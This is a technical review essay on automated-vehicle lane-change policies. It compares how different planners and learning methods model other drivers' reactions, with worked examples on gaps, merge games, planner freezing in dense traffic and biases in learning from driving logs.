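# Lane-change policies for automated vehicles that ignore how other drivers react: safety risks and interaction-aware designs

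## What a lane change asks of other drivers, and what a single-agent policy assumes about them

An automated vehicle's lane-change policy determines when to start the manoeuvre and how to steer, brake and accelerate during it. The policy may be a hand-written rule, an optimisation that the on-board computer repeats many times a second, or a neural network trained in simulation. All of these need some assumption about nearby drivers, who will respond to the manoeuvre and so affect whether it ends safely. Many published policies assume no response at all, and many others assume one fixed kind of response.

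### The manoeuvre

The ego vehicle is the automated vehicle under discussion. To change lanes, it must fit into a gap in the target lane, which is the free distance between the lead vehicle in front and the lag vehicle behind. *A Survey on Data-Driven Modeling of Human Drivers' Lane-Changing Decisions* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) rates changing lanes as riskier than following another car, because the driver must judge both lanes at once and adjust if somebody brakes or drifts across partway through the manoeuvre.

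*Agents for Traffic Simulation* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2008) calls a lane change discretionary when the driver expects better conditions in the other lane, typically a chance to pass a slow truck. A change is mandatory when the route or the road requires it, as when an on-ramp ends, the driver needs to exit, or a lane is blocked. The difference matters for safety because a driver can abandon a discretionary change with little consequence, while a driver on a ramp has a limited distance left in which to merge. The paper also describes a preparatory stage, in which the driver speeds up or slows down to line up with a gap and drivers in the target lane may cooperate by opening one.

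The person most affected by a lane change is the driver of the lag vehicle. *Cooperative and Interaction-aware Driver Model for Lane Change Maneuver* (Woo and Ahn, 2024) describes that driver's choice as slowing down to let the other vehicle in or speeding up to pass it first. The driver changing lanes must choose whether to move in ahead of the lag vehicle or let it pass, and neither driver can be sure what the other intends. The paper contrasts this with junctions, where signals settle most conflicts, and roundabouts, which have priority rules. Traffic law generally puts the duty of care on whoever is changing lane, so the paper slightly overstates the contrast when it says that no rules govern lane changes. But the ego vehicle cannot use that law to predict what the driver behind will do in the next three seconds.

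A common measure of danger is time to collision, the distance between two vehicles divided by the speed at which that distance is shrinking. Suppose the lag vehicle travels at 22 metres per second (about 79 km/h) and the ego vehicle moves in 30 metres ahead of it at 20 metres per second. The closing speed is 2 metres per second, so the time to collision is 15 seconds. If both vehicles travel at the same speed, the measure has no finite value, even if their bumpers are a metre apart. It also assumes that both vehicles hold their speed, so it is a forecast that leaves out reactions.

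### Two formulas for simulated drivers

Most research on lane-change policies takes place in simulation, and there the lag driver is usually a formula. The commonest is the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, introduced it in 2000 to reproduce jams on German freeways. It gives a driver's acceleration as

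$$a\,\bigl[\,1-(v/v_0)^{\delta}-(s^*/s)^{2}\,\bigr]$$

in which $s^*$ stands for

$$s_0 + T\,v + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v$ is the driver's speed, $v_0$ the desired speed, $a$ the maximum acceleration, and $\delta$ an exponent, usually 4, that sets how acceleration falls as $v$ approaches $v_0$. The bumper-to-bumper distance to the vehicle ahead is $s$, and the driver's desired distance is $s^*$. This desired distance is the sum of a standstill distance $s_0$, the speed multiplied by a time gap $T$, and a term that grows with the closing speed $\Delta v$. The driver's comfortable braking deceleration is $b$. On an empty road, the last term in the bracket vanishes and the driver accelerates towards $v_0$. When $s$ falls well below $s^*$, that term dominates and the driver brakes.

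The IDM deliberately brakes harder than necessary when a stop requires more than the comfortable deceleration $b$. For a driver approaching a standing obstacle, Treiber and colleagues compare the steady deceleration just sufficient to stop in time, $b_k = v^2/2s$, with the model's deceleration, roughly $b_k^2/b$. If stopping takes 4 m/s² and the comfortable value is 2 m/s², the simulated driver brakes at 8 m/s². This brings the situation back under control and makes the model collision-free in ordinary use. It also makes IDM drivers overreact when another vehicle cuts in and leaves a very small gap, which Treiber and Kesting (2010) list as a flaw in *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator*. The IDM is the standard stand-in for a lag driver, but Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing restricted their original study to a single lane and to phenomena in which lane changes are unimportant.

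MOBIL, short for "Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by Lane Changes", is a companion rule for deciding whether to change lanes. *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* presents it as a way to express both the benefit and the risk of a change in accelerations, which a model such as the IDM supplies. It has two conditions. The safety condition limits the braking that the change imposes on the lag vehicle:

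$$\tilde a_n \ge -b_{\text{safe}}$$

The incentive condition requires the change to be worthwhile:

$$\tilde a_c - a_c + p\,\bigl(\tilde a_n - a_n + \tilde a_o - a_o\bigr) > \Delta a_{\text{th}}$$

The subscript $c$ marks the vehicle considering the change, $n$ its new follower (the lag vehicle) and $o$ its old follower in the lane it would leave. Accelerations are written $a$ before the change and $\tilde a$ after it. The hardest braking the rule permits is $b_{\text{safe}}$, about 4 m/s² in Kesting and colleagues' account. The threshold $\Delta a_{\text{th}}$ prevents changes that would gain almost nothing. The politeness factor $p$ sets how much the followers' gains and losses count. A driver with $p = 0$ considers only their own gain, while at $p = 1$ the followers' losses count as much as the driver's own gains. Kesting and colleagues found lane changing realistic at values around 0.2,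 while Treiber and Kesting remark that most other lane-change models amount to $p = 0$.

In the example above, with Kesting and colleagues' parameters for a normal driver, the lag vehicle brakes at about 2.5 m/s² under the IDM, so the change passes the safety condition. The smallest distance that would pass is about 25 metres. It rises to 32 metres if the ego vehicle is travelling at only 18 metres per second and drops to 11 metres at 24 metres per second, so the rule accounts for speed differences without a separate clause. The politeness factor $p$ then determines how much acceleration the ego driver must gain to change lanes. If the lag driver had an open road before, the change reduces that driver's acceleration by about 3.6 m/s². With nobody behind in the old lane and a threshold of 0.2 m/s², an egoist ($p = 0$) changes lanes for any gain above 0.2 m/s². A driver with $p = 0.2$ needs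 a gain of about 0.9 m/s², and one with $p = 1$ needs 3.8 m/s² and will nearly always stay in lane.

MOBIL is a rule for a single vehicle that explicitly predicts how the lag driver will react, but it leaves out the negotiation between them. Treiber and Kesting deliberately omit the preparatory stages and model only the decision at the moment of moving. In their formula, the lag driver always gives way once the ego vehicle is in front.

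### The single-agent learning problem

Reinforcement learning replaces the hand-written rule with a policy learned by trial and error. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) gives the usual framework for one learner, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

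Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2021) train several vehicles together in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Lane Changing of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, but their description of each vehicle's task would work equally well for a single vehicle. The state is a table with a row for every detected vehicle, giving its position and speed along and across the road relative to the ego vehicle. The five actions are speeding up, slowing down, cruising, going left and going right. The reward is a weighted sum. A collision scores −1, with a large weight. The term for following distance is $\log(d/(v\,t_d))$, where $d$ is the distance to the vehicle ahead, $v$ is the ego vehicle's speed and $t_d$ is a chosen time gap, so it is negative when the ego vehicle follows too closely. The speed term increases as the vehicle approaches a set maximum speed, and other terms penalise harsh acceleration,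 harsh braking and each lane change.

Other designs are simpler. *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits* (2025) uses three actions (left, right, keep lane) and rewards speed minus a fixed penalty per lane change. The penalty is meant partly to reflect the effect on surrounding traffic, but it is the same whether the lag driver eases off the accelerator or brakes hard. MOBIL, which involves no learning, distinguishes better between these cases. Neither kind of reward directly penalizes a single learning agent for making other drivers brake, unless there is a crash.

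The other drivers enter through the transition probabilities. Write $x$ for the state, $u$ for the ego vehicle's action and $w$ for what all the other drivers do in that instant. Then

$$P(x' \mid x,u) = \sum_{w} \mu(w \mid x)\; F(x' \mid x,u,w)$$

where $F$ is the physics of moving vehicles and $\mu$ is the other drivers' behaviour. A single-agent learner never handles $\mu$ separately. It experiences only the left-hand side, by driving and seeing what happens next. If the simulator replays recorded trajectories, the other vehicles' movements follow the recording and nothing the ego vehicle does can alter them. If the simulator runs the IDM, they depend on the distances in $x$, and the ego vehicle changes those distances each time it acts. The lag driver's reaction is then part of the environment, and the learner can discover that moving over early makes the vehicle behind slow down.

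The survey on multi-agent learning notes that single-agent learning assumes a stationary and non-adversarial environment. "Stationary" means that the rule $\mu$ stays the same over time, but that rule can still specify how other drivers react.

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several vehicles learn at once, each with its own reward or a shared one. Each vehicle then faces traffic whose behaviour changes as the others improve, so $\mu$ is no longer fixed. But the vehicles can also learn to coordinate in ways that nobody programmed.

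### From scenery to strategist

The crudest assumption about another road user is that it stays where it is. This assumption is useless for a lag vehicle at motorway speed, but it is sensible for some purposes. *Interaction-Aware Predictive Environmental Control Barrier Function for Emergency Lane Change* (Quan, Falcone and Sjöberg, 2026) treats a road user who suddenly blocks the lane as a fixed obstacle for the few seconds of an emergency swerve.

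A slightly more complex assumption is that other vehicles hold a constant speed, which Quan and colleagues use as their baseline. In their scenario, the ego vehicle must change lanes immediately, but another vehicle occupies the lane beside it. If that vehicle holds its speed, there is no room, so the planner judges the lane change infeasible. If the driver brakes in response, a gap opens and the lane change becomes feasible. The assumption is too cautious in this case, but it is not cautious enough when the lag driver speeds up to close a gap that the planner predicted would be open.

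Predict-then-plan systems belong close to this point on the scale, however sophisticated their predictions. They forecast where everyone else will be, then plan a path based on that forecast. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, write the single-agent forecast as $P(Y \mid X, C)$, the probability of a vehicle's future path $Y$ given its past $X$ and its surroundings $C$. This expression does not include the ego vehicle's plan. A network trained on recordings of real drivers may well forecast that the lag vehicle will slow down, because drivers in the recordings often did. But it will make the same forecast whether the ego vehicle is about to change lanes or stay in its lane.

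Some policies assume that other drivers react by one fixed rule. MOBIL, for example, uses the IDM. The timing of the reaction is a weakness, because the standard IDM responds only once the ego vehicle has entered the lane, whereas people often respond when they see a vehicle edging over. Quan and colleagues therefore use a variant in which the lag driver starts treating the ego vehicle as its leader when the ego vehicle's predicted lateral position, a short time ahead, comes within a threshold of the lag vehicle's own. The size of the threshold represents the driver's willingness to yield.

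Real drivers differ, so a further step is to vary the simulated drivers too. Kesting and colleagues give IDM parameters for four kinds of driver. The last column below shows the formula's result for each in the running example, where the ego vehicle arrives 30 metres ahead and 2 metres per second slower.

| Lag driver | Desired speed (km/h) | Time gap (s) | Standstill distance (m) | Maximum acceleration (m/s²) | Comfortable braking (m/s²) | Braking after the cut-in (m/s²) |
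|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 120 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Timid | 100 | 1.8 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| Aggressive | 140 | 1.0 | 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Truck | 85 | 2.0 | 4 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 3.3 |

The same manoeuvre requires almost no braking from one driver and pushes another past MOBIL's limit of 4 m/s². In the IDM, the aggressive driver is the easiest to cut in front of, because the model represents aggression as tolerance of a short distance and never as refusal to give way. Something similar happens in Zhou and colleagues' simulations, which vary the human drivers' aggressiveness through MOBIL's politeness factor. That factor governs when those drivers change lanes themselves, but their response to a vehicle cutting in still comes from the IDM, so an "aggressive" driver yields as readily as a considerate one.

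Woo and Ahn instead use recordings of an American freeway to estimate how likely each acceleration of the lag vehicle is, given the two vehicles' relative position and speed. In one example, the vehicle changing lanes is 6 metres ahead and both vehicles are travelling at the same speed. The lag vehicle is likely to accelerate, whereas an IDM driver who had noticed the other vehicle would brake hard. Woo and Ahn chose the recorded cases by their own judgement, keeping those with a clear intention to yield or overtake, so the probabilities describe contested lane changes better than average ones.

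The most detailed models on this scale assume that the other driver also decides strategically, choosing whether to yield partly by guessing what the ego vehicle will do. These models usually rely on game theory, which requires the modeler to specify the other driver's goals. Woo and Ahn object that the result can depend too heavily on those assumed goals. Rahmani and colleagues add that a game may have several equilibria with no clear way to choose among them, and that real drivers are not fully rational. The scale therefore orders models by detail rather than safety, since a strategic model with the wrong goals could easily do worse than a constant-speed forecast with a generous margin.

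Single-agent learning has no fixed place on this scale. It takes whatever place the training traffic has.

### Why "single-agent" and "ignores interaction" are different complaints

The literature often conflates training a single agent with ignoring how other drivers react. In *LCS-TF*, a paper on a multi-agent lane-change system, Das and Won (2023) divide learning methods into those built around the ego vehicle and those with multiple agents. They say the first kind may perform poorly because it does not effectively account for the interaction between vehicles. Zhou and colleagues argue that a learner that treats all other vehicles as part of the environment will perform unsatisfactorily where several automated vehicles need to coordinate. Their claim is narrower and easier to accept, since a vehicle trained alone has no partner to coordinate with. Such a vehicle may still be able to anticipate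 a human driver's braking.

A policy that controls only one vehicle can still account for other drivers' reactions. MOBIL computes the follower's reaction, and Quan and colleagues' planner includes the lag driver's response in its safety constraint. *A Hybrid Input based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Lane Change Decision-Making* (2025) trains a single ego vehicle among many slower simulated ones and adds forecasts of its neighbours' trajectories to the state. Whether that policy learns to use reactions depends on whether the slower vehicles react during training, not on how many vehicles are learning. In *MAPLE* (2026), a training method for complete driving systems, increasing the number of reactive vehicles from none to eight, with the rest of the set-up unchanged, raised the success rate on a simulated driving benchmark by 4.8 percentage points.

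Rahmani and colleagues also give a practical argument for the single-agent approach. It is simpler and takes fewer resources to train, and it matches the information available on the road, where the ego vehicle must infer the lag driver's intentions from movement. The weakness they identify is that the transition probabilities during training differ from the real ones. A policy trained among IDM drivers learns that the driver behind will brake in time. Kesting and colleagues had warned years earlier that conventional traffic models assume rational drivers programmed to avoid collisions, and that the crashes that occur in such simulations "do not have explanatory or predictive power".

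Joint training does not remove this difference. Zhou and colleagues' vehicles share one set of network parameters and communicate with their neighbours, so each automated vehicle learns partly by interacting with copies of itself, while the IDM and MOBIL again simulate the human drivers. Rahmani and colleagues note that vehicles trained against one another may settle into conventions that people do not follow. Two such vehicles might merge smoothly at a distance that would alarm a human driver, and a policy that assumes a copy of itself is driving the lag vehicle can be as wrong about a human driver there as a policy that assumes no reaction at all.

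## Theory: how ignoring reactions leads to collisions, stalled merges and wrong forecasts

Suppose the ego vehicle enters the target lane at 20 metres per second, 20 metres ahead of a lag vehicle travelling at 25. If the lag driver holds that speed, the gap closes at 5 metres per second and the vehicles collide after 4 seconds. If the driver takes one second to react and then brakes gently at 2 m/s², the gap shrinks by 5 metres during the reaction and another 6.25 metres while the speeds equalise, so the vehicles stay 8.75 metres apart. If the driver instead accelerates at 1 m/s² from the moment of entry to shut the ego vehicle out, they collide after about 3.1 seconds, at a closing speed of about 8 metres per second rather than 5.

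In general, a lag driver who reacts after a time $\tau$ and brakes at $b$ uses up

$$\Delta v\,\tau + \frac{\Delta v^2}{2b}$$

metres of the gap before the speeds match, where $\Delta v$ is the closing speed at entry. Here a very mild reaction is enough. With a one-second delay, any braking above 0.83 m/s² prevents the collision, which is little more than lifting off the accelerator. The outcome is safe only in the sense that the cars do not touch, since 8.75 metres is less than half a second of travel at 20 metres per second, and the lag driver still has to drop back.

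A planner with a constant-speed forecast rejects this gap. MOBIL also rejects it, but because the IDM, with the "normal" parameters used earlier, predicts that the lag driver will brake at almost 20 m/s², about twice what a car can manage on a dry road. A forecasting network trained on recordings in which most drivers brake would accept the gap, and would be wrong if the lag driver accelerated. Which forecast is right depends on the driver behind, and these calculations don't show how common each kind of driver is. If the road ahead is clear, the ego vehicle can also limit how much the gap shrinks by accelerating after it enters. At 1 m/s², it reaches the speed of a constant-speed lag vehicle after the gap has shrunk by 12.5 metres.

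### Why better forecasts may not help

Rejecting one gap matters little if another soon follows, but in dense traffic a planner may reject every gap. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes this failure in robots moving through crowds and calls it the freezing robot problem. Once the environment passes a certain level of complexity, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes large, needless detours.

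The usual diagnosis blamed uncertainty. The area where each pedestrian might be grows as the forecast reaches further ahead, until these areas cover the floor, so the natural remedy is a sharper forecast. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that even a perfect one would not be enough. Write $f$ for the robot's path, $z$ for the paths of everyone else, and $c(f,z)$ for the cost, which combines the length of the robot's path with penalties for collisions. A planner that is unsure of $z$ chooses the path with the lowest expected cost, and

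$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_z\,[c(f,z)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_z\left[\min_f \; c(f,z)\right]$$

The right-hand side is the average cost for a robot that knows everybody's future path before it picks its own. Better forecasting cannot bring the average cost below this bound. Trautman and Patel reproduce a version of the argument in terms of this lower bound in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*. Each additional person in a fixed area adds another path to avoid, so the bound stays the same or rises. Trautman writes that it rises without limit, which also requires assuming that the paths eventually block every route. Even a few people walking shoulder to shoulder can force the robot into a long detour, although they would have stepped aside.

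In the inequality, the robot's choice of $f$ cannot change $z$, so "perfect" prediction means perfect knowledge of one fixed future. The bound does not apply to a forecast of how each person's path would change with the robot's own. Trautman's proof therefore applies only to non-reactive prediction.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested the idea in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, where a robot had to cross six metres of floor. In 488 runs with several planners and human remote operators, a planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner that expected it (63% of 126 runs against 19% of 108, according to Trautman and Patel's slides). Freezing was also a safety problem, because a robot without an acceptable path may choose a wild one. In one run, the robot hit a wall while making way for people.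 The researchers acknowledge that an operator stayed within a few metres of the robot and probably influenced the crowd. Above 0.8 people per square metre, all the planners failed consistently.

Trautman's remedy is to forecast the robot and the people jointly. The model multiplies their separate forecasts by a factor $1-\alpha\,e^{-d^2/2h^2}$ for every pair at every moment, where $d$ is the distance between the two, $h$ sets the safety margin and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the repulsion. This makes futures in which two paths come close improbable. The robot then follows its own path in the most probable joint future.

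He rejects the simpler method of forecasting how the crowd will move given the robot's path because it assumes everyone will give way, which would make the robot "overaggressive" and potentially dangerous. The warning is sound but doesn't apply to every such forecast, since one can assign a 30% chance to a person refusing to give way. His own method also expects cooperation at first. He answers that as the robot nears someone who will not move, observation outweighs that expectation and the robot goes around. There is time for this at walking pace, but the ego vehicle in the opening example has 3.1 seconds.

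### From crowds to lanes

The argument is simpler in a lane, where vehicles travel in single file and the only free space is the gaps between them. In traffic moving at 25 metres per second with time gaps of 1.5 seconds, there are 37.5 metres between bumpers. A planner that requires one second of clearance at each end of a five-metre car needs 55 metres. If the traffic is evenly spaced and nobody makes room, no suitable gap ever arrives, however accurate the forecast. This spacing corresponds to about 2,100 vehicles an hour in the lane, which is heavy but not unusual traffic. Real spacing is uneven and would offer some longer gaps, so the calculation shows that freezing can happen at motorway speed, but not how often it does.

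Saxena, Bae and colleagues (2019), in *Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, apply the freezing argument to a car that must change lanes before a dead end. In their simulation, the dead end is 5 to 40 metres away. The cars are four metres long and the initial gaps between them are 0.5 to 3 metres, so the ego vehicle can merge only if another driver makes room. Each simulated driver who notices the ego vehicle decides every 0.2 seconds, with a set probability, whether to slow down for it.

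Vehicles driven by the IDM and MOBIL rarely began a lane change there, and Saxena and colleagues note that neither model was designed for such dense traffic. A policy can therefore account for other drivers' reactions and still freeze, as MOBIL does because it cannot edge towards the lane to find out whether someone will make room.

Parts of the crowd argument apply poorly to lane changes. A robot among pedestrians can often avoid trouble by going another way. *Frozone* (2020) describes a method that identifies where pedestrians are likely to trap the robot and steers it away from that zone. It aims to reduce freezing in crowds of up to one person per square metre without assuming that pedestrians will cooperate. A car on a ramp has no such detour, which makes merging harder. A discretionary lane change, however, can wait until even a dense platoon has passed. Saxena and colleagues rule out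 waiting for a clear lane by keeping vehicles in the target lane throughout the 40-second limit. Pedestrians can also step aside with almost no effort, whereas a lag driver must brake and usually has priority. The argument therefore applies most strongly to mandatory lane changes in dense traffic with a deadline, and the cafeteria results cannot replace evidence about drivers.

Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) apply the same argument to cars in *INTERACT*. They also report that on nuPlan, a widely used test built from real driving logs, the strongest earlier planners that reasoned about other road users still used constant-speed forecasts, so the theory should not be read as a ranking of planners. A planner that cannot complete a dense merge can still score well overall if dense merges are a small part of the test.

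### Why waiting is not free

Although a stationary car seems safe, Saxena and colleagues count lost time and a lower average speed as drawbacks of stopping. On a motorway ramp, a stopped car also needs a larger gap to merge. If the lag driver holds a constant speed, an ego vehicle that enters $\Delta v$ slower than the traffic and accelerates at $a$ loses $\Delta v^2/2a$ metres of gap before it matches the traffic's speed. With $a$ at 2 m/s² and traffic at 25 m/s, the ego vehicle loses about 6 metres if it enters at 20 m/s, 56 metres if it enters at 10 m/s, and 156 metres if it starts from rest.

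Because the loss grows with the square of the speed difference, a vehicle that slows down to wait for a better gap then needs a much longer one, which makes further waiting more likely. If it instead pulls out from rest into a shorter gap, the lag driver has to deal with almost the full 25 metres per second of closing speed. While it waits, drivers coming down the ramp behind it meet a stopped car where they expect to accelerate. At 20 metres per second, with a one-second reaction and firm braking at 4 m/s², a driver needs 70 metres to stop. These calculations show that the hazard exists, but crash records are needed to establish how often it leads to a crash.

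### The merge as a game

A small game combines the danger of entering with the cost of waiting. Let a successful merge be worth 1 to the ego vehicle, a merge in front of a driver who refuses to yield −10, and waiting 0. If the lag driver yields with probability $p$, merging pays when

$$p - 10(1-p) > 0, \qquad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \tfrac{10}{11} \approx 91\%$$

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much the decision depends on the penalty for a mistake. Raising that penalty from 10 to 1,000 raises the threshold to 99.9%. If the penalty stays at 10 but the ramp is running out, so that waiting also carries a penalty, the threshold falls to 82% for a waiting penalty of 1 and 45% for a penalty of 5. The car will therefore wait too often if its designer sets no penalty for stopping in the merge lane, and will push in if that penalty is heavy.

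So far $p$ has been fixed, as it is in a single-agent policy, but the lag driver also chooses whether to yield. Suppose that driver's payoff is −1 for yielding, because of the lost time, whatever the ego vehicle does, and −10 for a conflict. Each cell below lists the ego vehicle's payoff first.

| | Lag driver yields | Lag driver holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Ego vehicle merges** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |
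| **Ego vehicle waits** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

The lag driver does best to yield if they expect the ego vehicle to merge, and to hold speed if they expect it to wait. Both "merge and yield" and "wait and hold" are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. With these payoffs, the lag driver should yield whenever the chance of a merge exceeds 10%. A fleet that always waits could therefore teach nearby drivers to hold their speed, and its forecast that nobody yields would then be correct.

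Real merges last several seconds, so the ego vehicle can learn about the other driver before it commits. *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (Qi, Aori and colleagues, 2025) models a ramp merge with a driver of unknown type. In this model, once the vehicles are close, a cautious driver aims to drive slightly slower than the ego vehicle, and an aggressive driver slightly faster. The paper describes several forms of model predictive control (MPC), in which the vehicle repeatedly optimises a short trajectory and carries out only its first step.

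One version plans for the worst the other driver could do, following the same logic as worst-case safe-distance rules. In the game above, that means planning for $p=0$ and never merging. Another considers several futures, but in all of them the other driver roughly maintains the current acceleration whatever the ego vehicle does. A reactive version includes both types of driver and their responses, and weights the two types equally. The most elaborate versions also update the probability of each type from the driver's behavior. They either reward the ego vehicle for actions that reveal the type or make plans that account for what it will learn later.

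Suppose the ego vehicle starts with a 50% estimate that the other driver is willing to let it in, then drifts towards the lane line. Suppose also that willing drivers respond by easing off 90% of the time and unwilling ones 10%. If the driver eases off, the probability that they are willing rises to 90%, just short of the threshold. A second, independent sign of the same kind would raise it to almost 99%. Probing can thus make an uncertain merge reasonable, provided that the percentages match how real people drive and the drift itself does not frighten anyone into swerving.

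### What a driving log teaches about yielding

The obvious place to find $p$ is a recording of human traffic. It can give the wrong answer even if it contains no errors.

Suppose human drivers want to merge in 1,000 encounters, and the lag driver is willing to yield in 500 of them. The merging drivers are good at reading cues, such as a slight easing of speed or a wave of the hand, so they merge in front of 450 willing drivers and mistakenly merge in front of only 25 unwilling ones. The log therefore contains 475 merges, and the lag driver yielded in 450 of them, or about 95%. An automated vehicle that ignores the cues and merges at every opportunity on the same road would meet a willing driver only 50% of the time.

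With the payoffs above, the planner calculates an expected gain of about 0.4 per merge, since 95% is above the 91% threshold. It actually loses 4.5 per merge on average. The log is accurate for merges that people chose to make, but the planner applied it to merges they would have declined.

In causal notation, the difference is between $P(\text{yield} \mid \text{merge})$, the frequency of yielding among observed merges, and $P(\text{yield} \mid do(\text{merge}))$, the frequency if the merge were forced regardless of circumstances. They differ here because the lag driver's attitude affects both the decision to merge and whether that driver yields. If the vehicle can detect the cues people use and merges only when they would, the 95% applies to it as well. Otherwise, more data of the same kind will not help, because the log contains no merges from encounters where the cues were bad, and so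 there is no record of how those lag drivers would have reacted. The 50% can be calculated only because the example specifies every driver's attitude.

This matters for a popular way of making forecasts interaction-aware. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that takes one vehicle's future path as an input when forecasting the paths of the others. A planner can use it to predict what the lag vehicle will do if the ego vehicle changes lanes. The network was trained on 19 million scenes, with the path the vehicle actually drove supplied as its future path. Including this input reduced the average forecast error by 10%.

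Tolstaya and colleagues measure how strongly two vehicles interact by how much knowing one vehicle's path changes the forecast of the other's. The averaged measure, mutual information, is the same in both directions, so it cannot show who influenced whom. In their own example, two cars in parallel lanes slow down together for a traffic light, and the measure identifies them as an interacting pair. They concede that the model cannot tell correlation from causation, and suggest first checking whether a driver would be likely to take the planned path. That check would catch bizarre plans, but it would miss the merges in the example above, because those are ordinary manoeuvres and the problem is which drivers they are made in front of.

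Simpler planners also have trouble telling whether a driver is reacting to the ego vehicle or to something else. *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) describes a method that predicts what a driver would do if the ego vehicle were absent, then attributes every deviation from that prediction to the ego vehicle. The paper describes this as a useful approximation but notes that the driver may instead be braking for a car three places ahead.

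Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, identify a separate fault that can arise even without hidden cues. A network that receives the ego vehicle's whole planned path can use the later part to forecast what other drivers do earlier, as if those drivers knew the plan in advance. In their demonstration, two cars are each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human-driven car is travelling at 8 metres per second and the robot car at 5, so the human would normally go first, but the robot accelerates hard. In the model's ordinary traffic, a car in the robot's position speeds up like this mainly when the other car has already begun to give way. A forecast conditioned on the full acceleration therefore predicts that the human always yields and the cars never collide. In 10,000 simulated trials of the actual manoeuvre, the human sometimes did not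 yield, and collisions occurred.

Tang and colleagues then used recorded city traffic to look for this leak in Trajectron++, an established forecasting network. They divided six seconds of the ego vehicle's future into three parts and measured how much each part improved the forecast for the first two seconds. The later parts should contribute nothing, since nobody can react to a movement that has not happened. Together they contributed almost two thirds as much as the first part. When the researchers blocked the faulty input, the later parts contributed practically nothing.

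Blocking the leak also made the network look worse on the likelihood score, a standard measure. Knowing the ego vehicle's future improved that score by 13.4% with the leak but only 4.8% without it, so a benchmark based on recordings would rank the faulty version higher. The average effects on position error were tiny, and Tang and colleagues did not measure crashes on the road, so the size of the danger is unknown. They expect it mainly in highly interactive scenes, which are rare.

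A planner can avoid the leak by forecasting step by step, with the other vehicles responding only to what the ego vehicle has done so far. The planner of Distelzweig and colleagues does this. They call the procedure exact conditioning on the plan, but in Tang and colleagues' terms it is an intervention, because the ego vehicle's future movements never influence the others' earlier ones. However, it does not solve the problem of the 1,000 encounters, because the cue there comes before the merge. A model can use events in the right order and still learn that 95% of lag drivers yield.

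Rahmani and colleagues regard this reliance on observation as perhaps the most pervasive difficulty in the field, and suggest that automated vehicles should deliberately probe human responses under controlled conditions. Simulation offers a safer substitute. *BranchDrive* (2026) provides a dataset of simulated situations, each rerun with different forced actions by the ego vehicle and recorded for the following 2.5 seconds. The reruns do not restore the starting state exactly, so the paper presents its results as matched comparisons, not exact causal effects. A simulator can also show only how its own drivers react, which depends on how they were programmed.

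### When the other vehicles are learning too

The discussion so far has assumed that other drivers' habits stay the same while the ego vehicle learns them. When several vehicles learn at once, those habits change, a problem called non-stationarity. An action that worked with a lag vehicle last week may then fail this week.

In the merging game, two learners that each switch to the best response to the other's last action can alternate forever between a collision and a needless stop. They first collide because the ego vehicle merges while the lag vehicle holds its speed. Both then adapt at the same time, so the ego vehicle waits, the lag vehicle yields, and both lose an opportunity to proceed. When they adapt again, the ego vehicle merges, the lag vehicle holds its speed, and they collide again. If they take turns adapting instead, the first to adapt determines which vehicle goes first. Practical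 training uses small, noisy steps, which usually break the cycle, but the general theory does not guarantee this.

Yan and Liu (2026), in *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, state that when several learners pursue their own rewards, there may be no equilibrium in which each follows a fixed, non-random policy. The usual method, where each vehicle improves its own policy step by step, may also never converge. They avoid both problems by designing the rewards so that whenever one vehicle changes its policy alone, the change in its own reward equals the change in a single function that is the same for all vehicles. In a game that meets this condition, which they call a Markov potential game, such an equilibrium exists and the step-by-step method converges to one.

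A proof that training ends in equilibrium does not rule out a vehicle that waits on the ramp indefinitely, because "wait and hold" is an equilibrium of the merging game. The proof also applies only to the vehicles in training, with the rewards their designer gave them, and not to a human lag driver, who may have different preferences.

Yan and Liu argue that single-agent training can produce risky or overly cautious driving because it ignores that other vehicles' behavior may be changing. The objection is fair if the vehicle will share the road with others that keep learning. But learning alone among simulated drivers with fixed rules is easier than learning alongside other vehicles, because training vehicles together introduces non-stationarity. This problem largely disappears for the trained vehicles once training stops and their policies are fixed, though people may keep adapting to them.

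### Two vehicles, one gap

Two automated vehicles can also come into conflict without a lag driver. On a three-lane road, they are level with each other in the left and right lanes, with a gap between them in the middle lane. Each correctly detects that the gap is empty and uses a non-reactive forecast in which the other stays in its lane, so both move in.

With lanes 3.5 metres wide and cars 1.8 metres wide, the facing sides of the two vehicles start 5.2 metres apart. If each drifts towards the other at 1 metre per second, they touch after 2.6 seconds. They cross their lane lines after 0.85 seconds, which leaves 1.75 seconds to notice and correct the mistake. A planner that updates its forecast several times a second can do that. But if both vehicles run the same policy and face mirror-image scenes, they turn back together, detect that the gap is empty again, and make another attempt.

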